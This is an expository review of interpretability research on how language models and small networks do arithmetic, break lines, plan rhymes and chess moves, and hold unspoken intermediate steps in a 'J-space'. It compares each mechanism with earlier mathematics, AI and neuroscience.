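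*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. It compares this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from several remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. A modulus of 113 can't be split exactly in this way because it is prime. But each neuron still responds to a group of sums that are close together on its circle, and the right answer is the one that all the groups share. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and this held for Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain MLPs. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) makes a similar claim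 in geometric terms.

Both descriptions may be correct, but they lead to different conclusions about whether Pizza was unknown in 2006. Zhong and colleagues call it "previously undescribed", while under McCracken and colleagues' description it is an approximate form of a theorem that is many centuries old.

### Numbers on a helix

A network trained only on sums may work very differently from a language model that learned arithmetic from text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B) on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got between 77% and 98% of them right.

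The models represent a number partly by its size, along a straight line, and partly by its position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with a circle makes a helix. For 36 + 59, the circle of period 10 puts 36 at 216 degrees and 59 at 324 degrees. These angles add up to 540 degrees, which is equivalent to 180 degrees, the position of 5, the last digit of the answer. On the circle of period 100, the angles add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. That circle is less precise in practice because neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart.

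To test whether the models use this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched a fitted helix into GPT-J in place of the real activation for the first number. The real activation raised the right answer's score by 8.34, compared with 7.21 for the helix and 6.13 for principal component analysis with the same number of dimensions. The helix did worse than principal component analysis on multiplication by 1.5 and on whole-number division, so it isn't a complete account of how these models represent numbers.

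In GPT-J, attention heads in the middle layers move the helices for both numbers to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then produce the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the model uses the Clock algorithm, which adds angles. There is good evidence that the model represents the sum as a helix, but the helix alone doesn't establish that the MLPs use this algorithm, because a model could compute the sum another way and then write it as a helix.

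Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had proposed such an alternative in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), after studying some of the same models. They found that individual neurons implement simple rules of thumb. One neuron might respond when the result falls in a certain range, and another when it ends in a certain digit. Each raises the scores of the answers that fit its rule, and enough of them together usually give the answer, although no single rule does.

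The two accounts are partly compatible. A wave of period 10 with its peak at 5 has a value of 1 for sums ending in 5 and at most 0.81 for all others. A neuron that responds only when the wave exceeds 0.9 therefore implements the rule "the answer ends in 5". One researcher could correctly describe this neuron as part of a helix, and another as a rule of thumb. They would still disagree about whether the model finds the last digit by a general operation on angles or by separate rules for different cases.

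### Two routes to 95

Lindsey and colleagues made an attribution graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59 and found two routes to the answer. One combines a feature for numbers near 36 with a feature for numbers near 60 to estimate a sum of about 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, and a feature that works like one entry in a lookup table for addition, to get a sum that ends in 5. Later features combine the two results into 95. The estimate can be off by up to 4 without changing the answer, because 95 is still the nearest number ending in 5.

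The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active on texts that contain no written sum. In one, the model had to predict the year of a journal article, which it could get by adding the volume number to the year before the journal began. Memorising "36 + 59 = 95" would not explain why the same feature was active there.

When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school: adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. The graph showed no such procedure. The model presumably learned that explanation from text written by people, while training on next-token prediction produced a separate mechanism for adding correctly.

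The two routes match parts of the helix. The circle of period 10 represents the last digit, and the line and the largest circle represent the rough size. But the studies used different models. It is unknown whether Claude 3.5 Haiku's table entries come from a more general operation on angles, and outside researchers can't check because the model's weights are not public.

### Six months after August

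*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would for an ordinary sum, and then converting 14 to February. Although the months of the year lie on a circle in many language models, Llama does not find the answer by moving half-way round it.

Researchers trained a search procedure to find small subspaces of the residual stream that carry the month, the number of months to add, and the result. The inputs are still separate just before the MLP in layer 18, and the result appears just after it. The same happens for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. The researchers then patched activations from one kind of problem into another. When they patched the activation from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered "February". When they patched the activation from "six months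 after August" into an ordinary sum, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. Over 60% of such patches gave the predicted number, counting those that were exactly 100 too high.

The model also distinguished a total of 3 from a total of 15, although both mean March. These are the same point on a twelve-month circle, which is hard to reconcile with a rotation. The researchers found the circle at the word for the month, but at the final token it did not reappear until layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

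This account also explains some of the model's mistakes. When the model wrongly answered questions about months, such as which month is twenty months after October, patching revealed the correct total (here 30) in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month.

Only 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, do the adding in all four tasks. They fall into groups, and each group computes the sum for one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. This is better evidence for addition on circles than the helix was, because these neurons perform the addition. Directions found using only ordinary sums could also steer the answers about months, weekdays and hours. However, the researchers had to amplify them tenfold, which suggests that the model has other information about the total.

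The days on the weekday circle may be seven separate directions that happen to be arranged in order, with nothing meaningful between them. If the circle were a continuous scale of time, Wednesday evening should lie a little closer to Thursday than Wednesday morning does. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tested this with sentences giving a clock time and a day, and found that 99.8% of the variation with time of day lay outside the plane of the circle.

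### When to start a new line

A model can still use a circle or curve elsewhere. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* describes a curve of character counts that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to continue text with lines of a fixed width, such as an old plain-text document. The model has to end a line before the next word would run past the margin, but it receives tokens, not characters, and isn't told the width.

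Barez and colleagues mention work from 2015 and 2016 that found neurons tracking line length in recurrent networks. A recurrent network can keep a running total as it reads, but a transformer has to reconstruct the count at every token. Claude 3.5 Haiku does this with attention heads in its first layers, which find the last line break and combine the lengths of the tokens since then. No single head produces an accurate count, but their outputs add up to a point on the curve that represents the count.

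The model also represents the width of earlier lines on a curve. To compare the two, certain attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other. As a simplification, suppose that both are circles on which each character corresponds to an angle θ. A head that rotates one of them by d steps gets the score

query · key = cos(θ(width − count − d))

This is largest when exactly d characters remain on the line. With d = 5, a line width of 60 and a count of 55, the two points line up and the head attends strongly to the previous line break. Several heads have different values of d, so together they give a fairly precise estimate of the space remaining. The real curves ripple through about six dimensions, which makes points far apart on the curve less likely to match by accident. The five frequencies in the modulo-113 network help in the same way.

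Finally, the model compares the remaining space with the length of the word it is likely to write next. It represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a straight line can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. If 5 characters remain and the next word needs 9, the model starts a new line.

The researchers tested this by editing the activations that represent the count, and the model's predictions of a line break changed as expected. They also used the mechanism to create an illusion by inserting "@@", which marks positions in files that list changes to code. This diverted the attention of heads that normally attend to the last line break, so the model wrongly estimated where the line should end. The researchers could therefore use their explanation to predict a mistake that would be hard to guess from the model's ordinary behaviour. The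 explanation covers a narrow skill, but unlike most explanations of large models, it traces the whole process from the tokens to the decision.

### Earlier versions of the same methods

Most of the mathematics in these mechanisms is old. Joseph Fourier was representing functions as sums of waves in 1807, and engineers have long known that shifting a signal changes the angles of its waves. Harvey Garner's *The Residue Number System* (1959) proposed computers that represent a number by several remainders and add each of them separately, without carrying. Tony Plate's *Holographic Reduced Representation* (2003) described vectors, in the style of a neural network, that behave like powers, so that combining the m-th power with the n-th gives the (m + n)-th. In terms of waves, this operation adds angles at many frequencies at once, much as the Clock does.

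Neuroscience had relevant ideas too. Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues showed in *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction* (1986) that many broadly tuned neurons in a monkey's motor cortex can together indicate a direction precisely, through a weighted sum of their preferred directions. Alexandre Pouget and Terrence Sejnowski's *Spatial Transformations in the Parietal Cortex Using Basis Functions* (1997) explained how a population of neurons could add the position of an image on the retina to the position of the eye, which is close to combining two quantities that lie on curves. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues argued in *Sources of Mathematical Thinking* (1999) that people use different brain systems for exact and approximate addition, a loose parallel to the two routes to 95.

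The features that represent character counts resemble place cells, the location-sensitive cells that O'Keefe and Dostrovsky reported. Each feature is active over a range of counts, and the ranges widen as the counts grow. Andreas Nieder and Earl Miller reported similar widening in neurons that respond to numbers of objects, in *Coding of Cognitive Magnitude* (2003). The model's handling of the margin also has a parallel in earlier work. In 2000, Tom Hartley and colleagues proposed that place cells get their input from cells that respond at particular distances from a wall.

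The Pizza algorithm is the most likely to be new. Its parts are elementary, but nobody has pointed to an earlier description of the whole procedure. However, researchers found it in small networks trained only on modular sums, and the 2006 test is about language models. The line-breaking mechanism comes from a language model, and its exact combination of rotated curves may also be new, but Yudkowsky excludes anything neuroscience had already described, which probably rules out most of its parts.

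Both mechanisms perform tasks that machines could already do in 2006. Blaise Pascal built an adding machine in the 1640s, and programs were breaking lines at a fixed width by the 1960s. These older machines were also more reliable than Llama 3.1 8B, which gets about one in fifty two-digit sums wrong.

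## How models plan ahead

Claude 3.5 Haiku has to estimate the next word's length to break a line of text before it gets too long. Writing the second line of a rhyming couplet is harder, because the last word has to rhyme and the words before it have to lead up to it. A model could write the line without considering the rhyme until the last word, or it could choose the last word first. Here, planning means that the model represents a future step and that this representation changes what it does now, so only the second method counts.

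Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, explain what evidence each half of this definition needs. For the first half, researchers have to change the representation and check that the later word changes. A successful probe isn't enough, because if a model always wrote 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many later tokens from its activations, although writing them takes no plan. For the second half, researchers have to show that the words in between also change, in a way that prepares for the new ending. Suppose a model reading "The capital of Texas" already represents "Austin". Removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later, but it would have written "is" in either case, so this doesn't show that "Austin" guided the step in between.

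### Choosing the rhyme first

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of that line, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like", and later raised the score of "rabbit".

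When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote that the hunger "was a powerful habit". Switching on a feature from another poem made the line end in "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it". Steering with the same features at other tokens had no effect. When the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. The rest of the line often changed to fit that word. For example, after a first line about grey clouds and rain, the model wrote "And all the world is wet and green".

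This is good evidence for both halves of the definition, at least in the published examples. It is less clear how often the model plans without any intervention. An injected feature is a strong artificial signal, and the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their dictionary may have missed some of these features, or the model may not plan ahead in the other poems.

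### The same test in open models

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma 2 2B. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", apparently without planning ahead. The features that raised the score of "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word. At that point, they combined cues about its sound with cues about compulsion from "had to grab".

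The same model did sometimes plan when it wrote short Python programs. In one task it had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. After the name of the list it wrote a comma, so that it could add a sorting instruction containing the 1. When the researchers suppressed features for "1" at an earlier token, the model wrote a closing bracket instead, and the program failed its tests.

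Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters in *What's the plan?*, and planning looked much more common. They averaged the activations at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added the difference to the activations at a single token of a new poem. With ten such groups of rhymes, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the models rhymed without steering, except in the weakest models. The words before the rhyme changed too. Gemma 2 9B had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards "-ight" it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

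Maar and colleagues tested whether the second line leads up to its rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply that word again. Every model produced a word from the intended rhyme group more often than would be expected by chance.

However, most of the models responded strongly only when the researchers steered at the last word of the first line. If that word is "brick", steering may only change the model's record of how "brick" sounds. A later component that uses this record to find a rhyme would then get the wrong sound, even if the model had not represented any future word.

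Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested the two places separately in 14 models. For example, they ran a model on a first line ending in "fright", but replaced its activations at the line break with those from the same line ending in "fear". When they did this at every layer, Gemma 3 27B used the new rhyme in 67% of cases. No other model, including Llama 3.1 70B, did so in more than 7%, although a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each family. In Gemma 3 27B, five attention heads carried most of the rhyme information to the line break. The patching used only five pairs of lines, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the small sample cannot explain the gap between 67% and 7%. Maar and colleagues could also steer Gemma 2 9B at the line break, so size alone does not determine which models use the rhyme information there.

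Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters come closer to improvising rhymes than to planning them. When the second line is nearly finished, features that represent the end of a line of poetry direct attention back to the first line, and the model retrieves the sound it needs to rhyme. Steering the sound features at the end of the first line changed the rhyme in up to about 40% of cases. But the words the steered model wrote before the rhyme made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original words did.

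That result is hard to reconcile with Maar and colleagues' conclusion that this kind of planning is universal. The conflict may come partly from the tests. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so a slight bias in the remaining words could affect the result. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while they compared the two sets of words, which could hide a slight bias.

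Both groups did find planning over one or two words. When Qwen-3 14B reads "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" are active before it writes "an". Switching off such features made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly preferred "a", amplifying them fivefold made "an" much more likely, even in smaller models. These effects mostly disappeared when the researchers froze all the other features, so the features for the planned word seem to affect the article largely through intermediate features for saying "a" or "an".

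### How many steps ahead

A planned rhyme is a single word, chosen several words early. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, instead measured how many dependent steps a model can work out before it writes anything. The model receives a list of links that form several paths of equal length from one centre, such as

1–7–4–9

1–2–8–5

1–6–3–0

and has to name the first stop on the way from 1 to 9. The stops 7, 2 and 6 all look alike from the centre. To find the right one, the model has to trace 9 back to 4 and 4 back to 7, or follow each path outwards. This example has a depth of 3, because there are three stops after the centre.

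| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth with better-than-chance answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small transformer (1.6 million parameters) | trained from scratch | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B | further training at the depth tested | 5 |
| Best further-trained models | further training at depth 5, then tested on longer paths | 8 |
| GPT-5.4, with written reasoning switched off | examples in the prompt | 7 |

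This measure is generous because a model passes at a given depth if it does detectably better than guessing for any one of the numbers of paths tested. Models trained directly at depth 6, 7 or 8 never did better than guessing, although models trained at depth 5 could handle those depths afterwards. So the difficulty seems to be discovering the method when training rewards only a correct final answer. Earlier work supports this: small transformers trained on a mixture of short and long paths reached a depth of at least 15. Models that Xu and colleagues trained to write out the steps could solve paths of depth 20 after only 20 training updates.

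The small transformer's attention usually concentrated on the links between the target and the centre when it had learned the task, and was spread almost evenly when it had failed to learn it. This suggests that the transformer works backwards from the goal.

### Tracking an Othello board

Planning in a board game also requires knowing where the pieces are now. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves, with no board and no rules. After training, about one in 10,000 of its top choices was illegal. A nonlinear probe of its activations misread the state of 1.7% of squares.

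The researchers edited this board by adjusting the activations with gradient descent until the probe decoded a different colour on one square. They then compared the model's top predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce (0.06 errors compared with 2.59), so the model can't have been matching these boards to memorised games.

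*OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, a 2024 analysis by jylin04 and colleagues, argues that the model computes the board using many separate rules, each covering a small part of it. One rule might be that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then the discs next to A4 in that row now belong to that player. This usually works, but it fails when the move captured discs only along a diagonal. Enough overlapping rules can still produce an accurate board.

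Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested such models using only their outputs in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). If a model tracks the board, it should allow the same continuations after any two lists of moves that lead to the same position. An Othello model trained on random games nearly always passed this test, but one trained on tournament games did badly, even though it nearly always chose legal moves. Local rules therefore may or may not combine into a consistent representation of the board.

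Representing the current board is not planning, and a model that only has to continue random games has nothing to plan. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) studied language models trained on written plans. A linear probe could tell from their activations whether an action was valid, most clearly from the middle layers onwards. A planner needs that information, but finding it does not show planning, because a model could tell whether an action is valid without looking any further ahead.

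### The move after next in chess

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, normally combines a neural network with a search through future positions. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search. The network is a transformer that chooses a move in a single pass. It has a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can look for a future move at the square where the piece would land.

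"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" used puzzles in which the player makes a strong move, the opponent has essentially one reply, and the player then makes a second strong move. The researchers altered each position slightly, for instance by moving a pawn, so that the combination no longer worked. They then patched activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. In the middle layers, patching the destination square of the player's second move, two moves ahead, had an unusually large effect and made the correct first move less likely.

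In a chess-playing network, one attention head carries information from the destination of the player's second move to the destination of the first. Removing this connection did more damage on average than removing all the head's other connections together. In positions where the network had found one best line, a probe could predict the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

Together these results satisfy both halves of the definition, and more clearly than most of the rhyme experiments, because the network uses the later move to choose the present one. But the researchers selected puzzles that a weaker network gets wrong, so the figures do not show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. Diogo Cruz extended the work in *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (2025) and found that the look-ahead behavior varies widely between positions.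 In some, the network used information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and there was evidence that it considered more than one line of play.

### Search and planning before 2006

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon explained how a machine could choose a move by examining future positions. By the end of 2006, Deep Fritz, a program that broadly worked this way, had beaten the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik. Leela's network can choose strong moves in a single pass, without searching, which programs of that time could not do. Look-ahead inside the network, an idea similar to Shannon's, explains part of this ability.

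Working backwards from a goal is nearly as old. The General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon described in 1959, compared the current state with the goal, chose an action that would reduce the difference, and made whatever that action required a new goal. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Thomas Bush and colleagues could read the network's planned routes from its activations and change its behaviour by editing those activations. The network extended its routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, which closely resembles the bidirectional search that Ira Pohl developed around 1970.

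The language results have precursors in psychology. Karl Lashley argued in *The Problem of Serial Order in Behavior* (1951) that a speaker must prepare later parts of a sentence before saying the earlier ones. Slips of the tongue provided some of the best evidence for this. Victoria Fromkin's *The Non-Anomalous Nature of Anomalous Utterances* (1971) analysed slips such as "a meeting arathon" for "an eating marathon". The speaker moved the "m" from "marathon" to "eating", but used "a", the correct article for "meeting". Qwen-3's choice of "an" before "accountant" depends in a very similar way on a word it has not yet produced.

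### Plans that last for hours

A model writing a couplet has to keep its plan for the last word for only half a dozen tokens. Agents built on LLMs can work for hours, searching files, running programs and changing their approach when something fails. Researchers have no comparable account of how an agent forms a plan, keeps to it through hundreds of tool calls and revises it.

The closest evidence comes from reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Paul Bogdan and colleagues measured the importance of each sentence in that reasoning by having a model continue 100 times from the same point and comparing the final answers. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The answer is 19 rather than 20, because each of the five digits takes four bits but the first 6 is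 0110, and its leading zero doesn't count. The model was on course to answer 20 until it wrote a sentence proposing to convert the number to decimal first. Continuations from that sentence usually reached the right answer.

Sentences that set out a plan or returned to an earlier step tended to have the largest influence. Some attention heads kept attending to a few of these sentences long after the model had written them. A plan can therefore persist just because it is in the text, where the model can use it when generating later tokens.

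Jake Ward and colleagues found a direction in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B that, when added to the activations of a reasoning model derived from it, made that model go back and try something else (*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, 2025). Adding the direction to Llama itself did not have this effect, so the later training must have connected an existing representation to a new behaviour. The experiment doesn't explain how the model recognises that its approach is failing.

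Research on tool use has mostly examined one decision at a time. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) looks for signs that an agent needs a tool in its activations just before each action. A linear probe predicted this well but did not identify what triggered the signal. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) looks for a reasoning model's decision to call a tool before the model has justified it in writing, then suppresses or adds that signal to see how the reasoning changes. Reading such signals is not enough to explain an agent's choices, just as a readable rhyme at the line break did not explain most models' couplets. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in LLM agents between the values they represent and the policy they follow.

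An agent's plan may be in its written reasoning, in a file of notes, or partly in activations that it recomputes from both at every token. Patching one token can't show which of these keeps the agent following its plan. Michael Bratman's older theory of planning suggests what to look for. He argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that a plan is useful because the person who has it does not keep reconsidering what to do. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff applied this idea to simulated agents in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991). They varied how often the agents reconsidered their plans and found that the best frequency depended on how fast the simulated world was changing. LLM agents also persist with some plans and drop others, but nobody appears to have found what inside the model determines which plans they keep.

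## How unspoken intermediate steps are held, used and reported

Models work out some intermediate steps without writing them down. When Claude 3.5 Haiku identifies Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Texas" appears nowhere in the text. Researchers found the Texas step inside the model with an attribution graph, which requires a trained substitute for the model's MLPs and covers only one prompt.

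In July 2026 Anthropic published a quicker way to look for such steps, the Jacobian lens (J-lens). Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and argue that the model keeps its intermediate steps in a small shared store that many of its parts can use.

The older logit lens, which skips all the layers after the one being read, works fairly well near the end of a model. It works badly earlier on, because a middle layer may represent a word along one direction while the output matrix looks for it along another. The J-lens corrects for this. Suppose someone changes one number in the middle layer very slightly and records how much each number in the final layer changes. The table of all such ratios is called the Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over a thousand prompts, including the effects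 on later positions in the text:

J = average of ∂(final stream at position t′) / ∂(middle stream at position t), for all t′ ≥ t

They then read an activation h through the average:

word scores = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

W is the output matrix, and norm is the model's usual rescaling. The logit lens is the same formula without J. For example, a stream of two numbers might store "spider" as (1, 0) in the middle layer, while the output matrix's vector for "spider" is (0, 1). Ignoring the rescaling, the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0 before the softmax. If the later layers usually turn a change in the first number into an equal change in the second, J converts (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the score becomes 1.

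Averaging over prompts matters because a single prompt's Jacobian also reflects how the model is using a concept in that prompt. Later positions are included because a model that has just read "Michael Jordan" isn't about to write "basketball", though it may need the word a sentence later. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of comments that Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda points out that most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens comes from these later positions.

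The method gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so unrestricted sums of these directions could probably produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few directions at a time, usually no more than 25, each with a positive strength. They call the set of activations that can be built this way the J-space.

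### A sport, a fruit and a sum

The researchers told Claude to think of a sport and then name it. The J-lens ranked "Soccer" highly just before Claude answered "Soccer". When they replaced the "Soccer" component of the activation with an equal amount of "Rugby", Claude answered "Rugby".

The J-lens selects directions for their effect on the model's words, which makes this result less surprising. The researchers therefore also represented concepts without the J-lens. They recorded the activation just before Claude replied to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split this vector into the part that 16 J-lens directions could reproduce (the J-space part) and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

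They repeated the swap with each part. They also split the representations of unspoken steps in two-step questions, where the J-space part carried roughly 10–15% of the variance:

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: new item among the top five outputs | Two-step question: new answer ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the vector | 59% | 61% |
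| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant J-space contents held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row is the most informative because it shows that the remainder's small effect came mostly from changing the J-space later on. For the naming column, the researchers rescaled both parts to the same size. The J-space part has 6.5% of the variance and so only about a quarter of the vector's length (√0.065), which means they enlarged it almost four times as much as the remainder. The naming figures therefore show that the J-space part has much more effect than the remainder at equal size, but not how much of an ordinary report it accounts for.

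Claude can also hold a concept in the J-space on request. When told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, it copied the sentence correctly, and in the middle of the word "crookedly" the J-lens ranked "orange" first across a range of layers. When it was told to work out 3² − 2, the readings included "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Without such an instruction, the target concept almost never appeared.

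When Claude was told to ignore a concept, the concept appeared in the J-space less often than when Claude was told to think about it, but more often than when nobody had mentioned it. Daniel Wegner and colleagues reported something similar in *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (1987), where people who tried not to think of a white bear kept thinking of one. On prompts that told Claude not to think about something, "damn" and words for failure each appeared in the J-space on more than 80% of trials. This may be self-monitoring, but the researchers have not shown that the failure itself, and not just the prohibition, triggers these words.

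### Turning France into China

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to get from webs to spiders and from spiders to eight. The J-lens found "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced it with "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, replacing the intermediate step with a randomly chosen alternative made the matching answer the model's top answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

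Swapping the intermediate step ("spider") took effect earlier than swapping the answer ("8"), by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, so the model seems to use the animal before it computes the number. If the direction for "spider" already contained some "8", so that swapping it changed the answer directly, both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

A model can use the same stored concept for several purposes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes prompts that ask for France's capital, language, continent and currency. Swapping "France" for "China" in the J-space changed the answers to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. The prompts name France, so it isn't an unspoken step here. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap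 was applied at double strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. Either Claude handles small numbers mostly outside the J-space, or the directions for number words poorly match the ones it uses.

The J-lens did work on a longer calculation. When Opus 4.5 evaluated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readings at successively later layers. Patching without the J-lens showed that the same depths mattered.

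### What Claude can do without the J-space

The researchers disabled the J-space by removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token, across a band of layers. They kept the directions for words the intact model was likely to write next, because removing those could have blocked the answer without affecting the reasoning. In the strongest version of the test, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Claude's summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. But Claude classified sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and found answers in a passage about as well as before. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

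A more precise experiment used passages in Spanish. When researchers replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, Claude said the language was French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. It still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The concept "Spanish" had been in the J-space for every task, but continuing the text didn't depend on it.

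When Claude continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines in roughly the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When asked how long a line was, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the J-space at twenty positions in the prompt. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed that answer to 65 but had no effect on where Claude broke its lines. The curve of character counts that earlier research found in Claude 3.5 Haiku may therefore guide line breaks without the count ever becoming available for a report.

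Gurnee and colleagues conclude that flexible tasks need the J-space and automatic ones don't, but nobody can say in advance which tasks are automatic. They suggest that one could define an automatic task as one that doesn't need the J-space, but that would make their conclusion true by definition. Practice alone doesn't seem to make a task automatic, since models see a great deal of translation in training and translation was among the tasks they did worse on without the J-space.

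### A theory from 1988

The division between what Claude can report and what it only uses reminded the researchers of a theory of human consciousness. In *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1988), Bernard Baars proposed that the brain contains many specialised processes that work in parallel and without awareness. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared "global workspace", which broadcasts it to all these processes. This would explain why people can describe and reason about only a little of what their brains do. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache developed a version based on neurons with long-range connections in *Towards a Cognitive Neuroscience of Consciousness* (2001).

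The comparison strengthens the finding because the theory makes predictions that the search method did not guarantee would hold. The J-lens selects directions only by their effect on future words. A workspace should have limited capacity, and in the middle layers about 25 J-lens directions were typically active at once, accounting for less than 10% of the variance in the activations. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at any time, and one or two in any single layer. A workspace should also broadcast its contents, and MLPs amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, while a small group of attention heads copied them from token to token.

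Dehaene and Naccache asked for a harder test in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* In their theory, information enters the workspace through "ignition", a sudden switch to one interpretation when the evidence passes a threshold. Their first draft said this had not been demonstrated, and Anthropic later added an experiment that gave Claude a blend of two country names, made by mixing the names' starting lists of numbers. In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it stayed near one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

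That supports the theory, but not decisively. The whole activation switched abruptly, not just the J-space part, and Janiak and colleagues had already found similarly sharp boundaries in the middle layers of other models. Transformers may settle on one reading of an ambiguous input for reasons unrelated to a workspace. Dehaene and Naccache also linked the workspace to memory across a gap. In preliminary results, disabling the J-space made it harder for Claude to predict a word from one several words earlier, but not from the word immediately before.

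Each successful prediction makes the J-space a weaker candidate for something unknown in 2006, because it matches something neuroscience had already described. AI also had its own version. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman et al., 1980) described separate programs for sounds, words and phrases that cooperated by posting hypotheses on a shared "blackboard". Lev Vygotsky's *Thought and Language* (1934) anticipated the idea of silent reasoning in words by describing how children's talk to themselves turns into inner speech.

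The J-space differs from the older proposals in some ways. Dehaene and Naccache expected a workspace in the brain to have its own cells, whereas the J-space shares its units with everything else the model represents. They also note that loops sustain activity in the brain's workspace. A transformer instead has only its successive layers and the tokens it has written. A new way of performing a workspace's functions might count as a new arrangement of known parts. But Gurnee and colleagues have not found what causes a concept to enter the J-space, so we don't yet have a complete mechanism to judge.

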